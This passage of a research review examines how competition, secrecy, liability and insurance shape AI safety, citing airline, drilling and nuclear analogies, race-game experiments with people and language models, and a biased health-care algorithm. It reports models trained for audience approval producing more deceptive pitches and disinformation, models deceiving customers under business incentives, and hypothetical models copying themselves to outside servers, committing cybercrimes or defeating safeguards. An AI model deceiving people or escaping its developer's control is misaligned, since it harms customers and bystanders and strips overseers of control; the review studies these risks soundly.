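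| Rare and large | A firm uses another company's AI coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

Present harms fall on both sides of this division. A person injured by a chatbot is usually a customer. The families whom the Dutch tax administration accused of fraud were not, and neither is a job applicant rejected by a screening program, because the employer buys the program. The employer may lose a good recruit, but the applicant bears most of the harm and has no purchase to withhold. A catastrophe would also mostly strike outsiders. When outsiders are harmed, whoever decides how much care to take bears little of the harm from carelessness. Accountability is supposed to correct that externality, so where it is weak,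 both present harms to outsiders and catastrophes become more likely.

### Why fixing hallucinations pays

A language model *hallucinates* when it presents an invented claim as fact. Banks and other businesses hesitate to rely on a model that does this for important work, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers from its rivals. Trout concludes that AI companies have a strong commercial reason to work on the problem, whether or not anyone sues them.

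The argument is that safety is part of a product's quality. Buyers who know about a danger pay less for the product, so the seller bears the cost of the danger. If a precaution costs $6 per customer and spares each customer $10 of expected harm, the seller can raise the price by $8 and both are better off. When rival products are close substitutes, firms may spend more on safety than it is worth to society, because each improvement also takes customers from competitors. When products differ more, customers are slower to switch, and a firm can increase its profits by spending less on safety.

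This works only if buyers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. In most of the economic models that Trout reviews, the less buyers know about a product's safety, the further safety falls below the level best for society. Trout thinks people can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, since hallucination rankings and reviews are easy to find. But few users know how a company collects and uses their data, and a user whose delusions a chatbot gradually reinforces will have trouble noticing. Businesses that build AI into their operations may find the risks even harder to judge, because the systems are complex, change quickly and depend on training data that outsiders cannot inspect.

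Opacity therefore weakens the benefit of competition. A company that pays for a precaution its customers cannot see has higher costs than its rivals and nothing to advertise. Reputation can partly replace the missing information, but less well when there are many competitors or their products are very similar. Insurance can also help, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to check a product before vouching for it. Insurers including Chubb and Munich Re, and several start-ups, already sell cover for small and medium-sized AI failures.

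### Safety spending by model providers and their clients

Many people use AI through a company that has built its service on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the provider bears no direct loss.

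Both the provider and the firms can pay for safety training. The provider chooses how much to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm. The firms add any training of their own and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b/N^β,

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, N is the amount of safety training behind the firm's version, b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, and β is how quickly they fall as training increases. A firm that does its own training continues until one more training example costs more than it saves, which happens at

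N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here λ is the price of a training example, and A measures how much the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises.

If the firms coordinated to maximise their joint profits, the same formula would hold with a smaller A. A safer model lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain to the firm but mostly a transfer within the industry, so competing firms spend more on safety than coordinating firms would. With five firms, β equal to 1 and fairly similar products (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical), competition raises safety training to about 1.9 times the level that would maximise industry profit.

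Adding competitors, however, can reduce safety training. When more firms share the same market, each earns less profit and so gains less from lowering its costs. With the same numbers, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's level of safety training by about 20%. Two competing firms also do less safety training than would be best for the industry and its consumers together, even by Tsoy's main measure of welfare, which leaves out direct harm to consumers.

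The provider does too little safety training because the benefit goes to every firm that uses the model, and access fees return only part of it to the provider. Suppose that bargaining gives the provider half the gains, that the firms pay by subscription, and that the provider's general training data is only moderately useful for each firm's task (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation). As long as the firms also train the model themselves, the provider then uses a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so the product is just as safe but costs more to make safe. If the firms do no training of their own, the provider's shortfall makes the product less safe.

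Tsoy also finds that if the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the amount of safety training stays the same, because the provider recovers the money through higher access fees. Adding new liability increases safety training if training can prevent the accidents. If it mostly cannot, the extra cost makes the whole business less profitable and may reduce spending on safety.

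The model covers errors such as toxic language or bad advice, which become steadily rarer as training data accumulates, and excludes catastrophes. It assumes that additional safety training does not make a product less useful, and it gives no advantage to the firm that releases first. Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about competition because in their race every precaution slows a developer down. Both results can hold in the same company, which might compete hard to stop its chatbot from insulting customers while rushing tests for dangers that customers will never notice.

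### Why guarding against rare disasters pays little

A customer can compare the mistakes of two chatbots in an afternoon, but cannot tell which developer is less likely to cause a disaster in the next ten years. Trout argues that a company that reduces that likelihood gains no reliable advantage over its rivals. The company pays for the reduction now, but the disaster it prevents might have happened long after the managers responsible had left.

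Fear of bankruptcy does not necessarily make a firm more careful. In a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric, which Trout discusses, a firm that mainly fears ruin from an accident may take more care than is efficient. A firm that mainly fears ruin from poor sales takes too little, because spending money on precautions makes that kind of ruin more likely. Trout expects many AI start-ups to behave like the second kind of firm. They have been growing fast at a loss, and if they fall behind, they could lose their investors' support much sooner than a disaster could lead to a lawsuit.

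Safety research is also expensive to start and easy for others to copy. A company that finds a better way to control an untrustworthy model pays for the whole project, while its competitors may learn the method from publications or departing staff. More competition makes this worse because each company has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Customers do pay for some research that also reduces catastrophic risk, since a model that follows instructions reliably is more useful and easier to control. But other improvements they pay for, such as factual accuracy, may not stop a model from copying itself to another server.

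Finally, a disaster at one company could turn the public against the whole industry. Each developer bears only part of the damage that its own accident would do to the industry's reputation, so each has a reason to rely on the others' caution. Gan's model has a similar externality, in which a laboratory weighs only its own share of the loss from a catastrophe. Even companies that cared only about the public good might not avoid the problem because, as Trout points out, the more developers can each release a dangerous system on their own judgement, the more likely one of them is to judge wrongly.

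### How the threat of damages makes firms careful

Liability can protect people who aren't customers and so can't put pressure on a developer by refusing to buy. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. If it must compensate all the victims, the precaution saves it $100 million a year in expected damages, so it has good reason to pay for the precaution. This incentive doesn't depend on whether the victims are customers or whether anyone outside the company knows about the precaution.

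The threat weakens when victims cannot prove their case. If courts traced only one such accident in four to the developer, the expected saving would fall to $25 million, less than the precaution would cost. Many present harms are similarly hard to prove. A job applicant may never learn that a program rejected the application, let alone that it treated similar people differently. Trout expects a related difficulty with disasters caused by many interacting AI agents, because a court might be unable to tell whose agent caused the damage.

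The threat also weakens when the developer is *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor to pay for the damage it could cause. A firm with $4 billion can lose at most that much in the $20 billion accident. The precaution is then worth $20 million a year to the firm, which is less than it costs, even if courts work perfectly. Judgment-proofness matters most for large accidents, because a small company can usually pay for a small harm.

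Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. To break even, an insurer that covers the full $20 billion would have to charge about $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so taking the precaution would save the firm $100 million a year in premiums. The law has to compel the purchase because a judgment-proof firm has no reason to insure against losses it would never pay. Insurance also creates *moral hazard*, because a firm that knows its insurer will pay may take less care. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer can see what precautions the firm takes and either sets the premium accordingly or refuses to insure careless firms.

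### Whether frontier AI companies are judgment-proof

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness, the inability to pay the damages a company owes, is not the main problem with the leading AI developers, though Trout had argued in earlier work that it was. Trout's test is whether a company could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 and could pay easily. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic could perhaps have raised the money, unless the accident frightened off their investors.

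At the time, Trout put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year and growing fast, although the start-ups that trained the leading chatbots were still losing money. Trout therefore expects each start-up to become either rich enough to pay such a claim or far too poor to do so.

Trout considers other causes of carelessness at least as important: the race for market share, the poor returns on safety research, the industry's shared reputation, and the overconfidence of founders. As one argument for this, Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout guesses that they wouldn't, but this is an intuition about two people, not a measurement.

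The finding is also limited because Trout chose $20 billion as about the most that insurance could cover, and a catastrophe could do far more damage. A company with assets of $400 billion would be judgment-proof against a pandemic that cost $2 trillion, since it could pay at most a fifth of the damages. Trout's finding that compulsory insurance would do little to make the richest developers less judgment-proof therefore does not show that they face the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause.

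Trout still favours compulsory insurance for them, but for other reasons. An insurer does not care which of its clients wins the race, so it has no motive to trade safety for speed. It could set minimum standards and fund research whose benefits no single developer can keep to itself. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, and would prefer a single specialised insurer jointly owned by the developers. Trout sees much less need for the government to intervene in accidents that harm customers.

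### Why damages cannot deter extinction

If AI caused human extinction, no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay. A developer therefore cannot expect to owe damages, however rich it is and however clear its fault. It may be cautious for the sake of its own survival, but liability gives it no further reason to be. No commercial insurer could cover the loss either.

Liability can still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, if the precautions that prevent survivable disasters also prevent fatal ones. Trout relies on this link, and so does Tan, who argues that liability would reduce both small and existential disasters. The link is plausible where survivable and fatal disasters differ only in scale, for instance if a model escapes from its developer's computers and the outcome depends on whether people manage to stop it. It is weaker if the fatal disaster would involve a more capable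 system that defeats safeguards that had worked until then.

Trout suggests that a government could also charge developers in advance, collecting premiums for disasters that no private company can insure and spending the money on safety. The premium would act as a tax on dangerous activity, so it would not depend on anyone surviving to claim compensation. But to set the premium, officials would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

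### AI liability law in 2026

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable without proof of fault if a defect kills or injures someone, including through medically recognised psychological harm, or if it damages private property or destroys personal data. The rules apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and they protect bystanders as well as buyers. But discrimination or purely financial loss alone does not justify a claim, so an applicant rejected by a biased program must rely on other laws. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

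The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. Victims sue mainly under state law, for negligence or for defective products, and courts are still working out how far those rules apply to AI. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, but both rely on the state attorney general to seek penalties, and neither gives victims a new right to sue.

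Insurance follows a similar pattern. According to Trout, brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen by 2025, although insurers had begun to add exclusions. Almost all policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. Victims of the largest accidents are therefore the least likely to receive compensation.

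### Airlines: profits and accidents

Studies of other industries test parts of this theory. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) examined whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. It covered 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents per departure with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. An accident can lower an airline's profits that year, so using the earlier margin kept this effect from being mistaken for a cause of the accident. The study also controlled for flight length, airline experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and general changes from year to year.

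When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower (about 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42). The estimate for the whole sample is imprecise. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so the result is unlikely to merely reflect good managers who run airlines both safely and profitably.

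The effect appeared to be concentrated in small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with roughly 15% to 20% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to establish whether the two groups differed, so Rose also looked at reported incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each additional percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents. At large airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, though careful airlines may report more of them.

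According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, however, a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines that missed or exceeded their profit goal by 10% were 7% less likely to have an accident. This suggests that managers economise on safety more when a small saving could decide whether they reach a target than when they are simply short of money.

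Neither study measures competition directly. In a separate review, Rose describes the fear that price competition would erode the less visible aspects of quality after the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. The 1990 study found no rise in accident risk after deregulation, but this does not show that airlines competed on safety. Savage concludes, in a chapter on airline competition, that airlines rarely compete openly on safety because of market failures. Federal safety rules applied throughout the period Rose studied and may have limited how far a struggling airline could cut back.

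For AI, these results support the narrower claim that financial pressure can reduce care, even when the people at risk are paying customers. They apply better to a small AI company that is running out of money than to a large one whose investors will cover its losses. Airlines also have a federal safety regulator and reliable accident counts. A failing AI company can probably cut precautions with less chance of being noticed, so the effect could be larger, but no comparable data on AI companies exist to test this.

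### Oil drillers: compulsory insurance

The best evidence on judgment-proofness comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines an insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas companies to escape liability through bankruptcy. The 2001 law required firms to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, according to an American Economic Association summary. Insurers set premiums based on a company's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs.

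The requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the lost output. Some high-cost drilling, which may have done more harm than good, stopped. The improvement is what one would expect if being judgment-proof had made small firms careless. But it came partly from less drilling, so it does not show how much more care the remaining drillers took per well.

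The result applies best to small AI companies that could cause expensive but familiar kinds of damage. Insurers in Texas could look at a driller's record, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a premium. Compulsory insurance could also shift business to the largest AI developers, as it shifted drilling to the largest oil companies. That would increase the concentration of power, which some people already count among the harms of AI. Concentration helped in Texas because the larger drillers had better records, but the largest AI developers may not be the most careful.

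### Pollution: conflicting results

Like many present AI harms, pollution is frequent, spread over many people and borne mostly by outsiders. Trout cites two studies of how competition affects it. Farber and Martin (1986) found that firms in more concentrated industries, where a few companies make most of the sales, invested more in pollution control, such as treating wastewater or recycling toxic chemicals. This fits the theory that a company with larger sales can more easily recover a fixed cost. *The Effect of Competition on Toxic Pollution Releases* (Simon and Prince, 2016) contradicts Farber and Martin's finding.

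One study measured efforts to control pollution, while the other measured the pollution released. A large company might spend more on controls and still pollute more because it produces more. Trout suspects that competition has several opposing effects and considers the evidence too limited for confident conclusions. This evidence gives no good reason to expect that either more competition or less would by itself reduce AI harms to outsiders.

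### Nuclear power: an industry that polices itself

Nuclear power is the closest parallel to a rare disaster that damages a whole industry. In 1979, a serious accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused a public and regulatory backlash that hurt every American operator. The operators realised that each depended on the others to run their plants safely. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and gives their managers report cards, and a jointly owned insurer that accepts only members of the institute. The inspections now affect the premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

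The operators did not do this earlier, although they already had liability insurance and the insurer made some effort to monitor them. A 1975 amendment had also made them all share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they would pay only after the accident, and this distant obligation did not lead them to inspect one another. Trout takes this as evidence that a shared insurer works better when its members pay in advance and have a say in how it runs. The case also supports Trout's view that AI developers will not create such a body unless a government pushes them to, since the operators came together only after an accident.

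Government also helps keep the nuclear arrangement working. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but the federal regulator can revoke an operator's licence, and the prospect of stricter rules discourages the industry from relaxing its own. AI developers who tried to police one another would probably need backing from a similar authority, particularly against a company that cared more about beating its rivals than about the industry's reputation.

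## Experiments on competition and unsafe choices

Several recent experiments have put people or language models into simulated AI races and markets. Researchers can choose what to vary in these experiments, whereas studies of airlines and oil drillers rely on differences that happened to occur. However, none of the main experiments includes a group that faces no competition, so they provide less evidence about the effects of competition than their titles suggest.

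### People in a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online, each playing a company in a race for technological supremacy. Each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points right away, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

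Choosing Unsafe put players at risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% cap, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so those who lost the race kept their points from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

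The paper's formulas give these expected earnings, in points, for players who make the same choice in every round:

| Cap on risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At the 10% cap, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At the higher caps, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice. But a player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit. A rival who chooses Unsafe in one round and Safe in the rest wins by half a step, and the rival's risk of a setback is only 10% in a nine-round race with a 90% cap.

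Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and they expected appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often players chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at the 60% cap and 56.4% at the 90% cap, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

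The researchers then added the group with the 10% cap, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but 69% of that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex, risk preference and the influence that paired players have on each other.

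A setback penalizes the careless player, as liability law tries to do. Raising the maximum penalty from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how people played. This is only weak evidence about liability, because players could escape the penalty by losing the race.

### What predicted Unsafe play

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one analysis, this made the odds of an Unsafe choice about 2.4 times as high. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

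The association is weaker in the preregistered type of analysis, where it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). That analysis gives each pair its own baseline, so part of the stronger result may come from some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, rather than from one player provoking the other.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weak, despite the paper's title. Players who were behind chose Unsafe significantly more often only when both players had just chosen Safe, and only if the analysis controlled for the player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without that control). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Unsafe moves also put a player ahead, so it is hard to tell whether position affects unsafe choices or results from them. Fernández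 Domingos and Han warn against interpreting these associations as causal.

They also acknowledge that they never varied competition. Every player raced a rival for the same prize, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without a rival. A control group could have faced the same choice between speed and safety with a fixed prize and no rival.

A second limit they name is that the risk fell on the player alone. An AI company that skips a test may endanger customers, bystanders or, in the worst case, everyone. People might take more risks when others bear the loss, or fewer out of concern for them. The game was also short, with only two players, no regulators and no reputations to protect.

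### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of 340 human players.

People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. The researchers compared the games with eleven typical sequences of moves. People's games included all eleven, all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two, and more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games matched none of the eleven.

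The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, whereas GPT-5-nano's moves depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the 10% cap and almost never at the 90% cap. An evolutionary model of the game, in which players copy strategies that earn more, also predicts a sharp drop in Unsafe play, which the human players did not show. With the model's standard settings, Unsafe play falls from 98.0% at the 60% cap to 1.9% at the 90% cap.

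The researchers added a sentence to the instructions describing how the executive played by the model felt about risk. Changing this description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human participants' own attitudes to risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this thoroughly only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time.

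They also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. In most formal models of AI races, danger increases with the number of competitors, but here the rate of Unsafe choices did not rise steadily. However, the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these races do not isolate the effect of adding competitors.

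Pham and colleagues state that the game does not model real AI companies, which face regulation and can communicate with each other. Their results are more relevant to AI agents that might one day make such decisions for a company. Two firms under the same competitive pressure could then take very different risks because they use different models or describe their attitude to risk in different words.

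### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a more familiar kind of competition, in which AI systems write to attract customers, voters and followers. The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, speeches for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

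The training and testing worked as follows:

1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, read both messages and picked one. Each had a short biography. One of the paper's examples is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. El and Zou trained the model to produce messages like the one the majority had picked. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated readers' comments.
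4. The trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages of both for harmful content.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

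In these figures, the gains are absolute changes, in percentage points, while the harms are relative changes, mostly from low starting points. The trained model won 56.3% of its contests, compared with the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% of the total to 2.60%, which is a 14.0% increase but only about one extra pitch in 300. Disinformation on social media rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. That change is larger in absolute terms too, at about three extra posts in 100.

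Two of the pairs also combine results from different training runs. The Llama version that gained 6.3 points in sales had only 5.7% more deceptive pitches, which is less than the variation between repeated checks. The gain in vote share comes from Llama, but the election harms paired with it come from Qwen. The table below pairs each run's gain with the harm from the same run and includes only the text-feedback version.

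| Task and model | Win rate against untrained version | Harm | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Deceptive pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Deceptive pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
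| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |

Harm rose in five of the six runs, but not in proportion to success. Qwen barely improved at selling, yet its deceptive pitches rose by two fifths. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here, because GPT-4o checked only for numbers that did not appear in the source text. A post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80 counted as disinformation. A correct figure that the model that wrote the post had learned in earlier training would also count, but a false claim without a number would not.

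El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described only by age, sex, income, education and the type of area they lived in. The trained models won at least as often on average. Deceptive pitches and populist rhetoric rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 6%. The increases in deceptive pitches and populist rhetoric are therefore the more dependable results.

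El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on real people, who preferred its sales pitches to the untrained version's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. This suggests that training on simulated customers can make pitches more appealing to real ones. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats the choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products. El and Zou did not measure whether the pitches misled anyone.

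### Competition or the pursuit of approval

El and Zou attribute the harms to competition, but their design cannot separate competition from optimisation for approval. Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, and no rival adapted to that model's messages. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way. To isolate competition, the researchers could have compared this training with a version in which readers rated each message on its own.

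El and Zou's simulated market also leaves out ways competition can protect customers. The simulated shoppers saw the sales pitches but not the original product description, so they could not check a claim. They also could not return a disappointing product or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and punish fabricated information.

Other experiments show that pursuing approval can lead models to behave dishonestly even without a competitor. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to play a prosecutor and rewarded them for persuading a simulated juror, with no rival lawyer. When the juror was hard to persuade, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. Penalising dishonest and coercive tactics more than halved their use, but also made the models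 less persuasive. A company with close rivals might be less willing to accept that loss, so competition could discourage companies from fixing a fault it did not create, although this experiment does not test that.

The goal in a model's instructions can change its behavior without further training. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way until they were instructed to persuade. They then praised the sponsored books far more warmly, though outright false claims rose by only three percentage points.

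Competition does not always reward deception either. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language models bidding against one another deceived by default. Explicit permission to deceive made their bids more deceptive but did not help them win. If more deception does not win more business, competition gives a company no reason to encourage it.

It is also unclear how far El and Zou's results apply to newer models. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports tests in which models had a business incentive to deceive customers but no instruction to do so. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never deceived customers in most of the domains. Llama-3.1-8B, one of El and Zou's two models, deceived them much more widely, but so did the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Even a model that doesn't deceive customers under such an incentive might learn to if a company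 trained it on customer approval.

Developers can block some of this training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, its safety checks rejected the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

### The links that experiments have tested

For competition to cause harm through AI, it must make developers less careful. The best experimental evidence that competition has this effect comes from outside AI. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of earlier work, people in contests often take more risks when the winner takes a larger share of the prize, or when they are unlikely to win. Unlike the AI race game, those experiments varied the terms of competition, but they rarely involved a race in which risky choices also brought faster progress.

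The next link is between developers' choices and their systems' behavior. Experiments by El and Zou and by Wei and colleagues tested part of this link and showed that training models for approval can make them more deceptive. The harms at issue are present ones, such as misleading sales pitches, which mainly hurt customers, and political disinformation, which also affects people who never chose to use the system. However, the experiments measured harmful text, not harm to its readers, and did not test whether competition leads companies to train models this way.

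None of these experiments tests whether competition raises catastrophic risk. The setback in the race game ended only one player's earnings, whereas the disaster in most formal models harms every competitor. A closer test would make one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings and compare pairs who compete for a prize with pairs who share it. Secrecy would need a separate comparison, since players in the existing game could see each other's moves, progress and risk after every round.

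## Technical failures that arise without competition

Competition, secrecy and weak accountability concern how organisations behave. The other root cause Brauner and Chan named is technical, namely that designers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. If this is the deeper cause, a developer with no rivals, no secrets and full liability for damage could still cause harm now, and might still cause a catastrophe.

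A developer has to *specify* the system's aim, in practice by choosing something a computer can measure, such as a cost, a rating or a test score. The developer also has to *verify* that the trained system pursues that aim in situations that training did not cover. Researchers call a system *misaligned* when it ends up with goals its designers did not intend. Grey and Segerie point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that this can happen despite good intentions.

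### The health-care algorithm

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing help and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, comparing the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

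At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

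The software did not use patients' race. It predicted how much their care would cost the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors kept Black patients from getting as much care.

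To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in its top 3% | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
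| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but identified somewhat fewer of the most expensive patients. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black; it would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores.

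The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced predicted cost with an index that combined cost and health, and left the rest of the system unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Competition does not explain this mistake well. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies developed and used similar algorithms, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used by how accurately they predicted cost. One purpose of the programmes was to save money, but an organisation can want to do that even if it has no competitors.

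Opacity could easily have prolonged the harm. Obermeyer and colleagues note that most large-scale algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can document a disparity but have trouble finding its cause. These researchers, however, could see both the software's predictions and the patients' later outcomes. The public learned less. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the study did not identify the developer and that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment.

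More testing of the usual kind might not have helped. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. But testing for bias need not require much data, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that can identify the biased measure from the records of 1,024 patients. The main obstacle was that developers would not test the measure unless they already suspected a problem with it.

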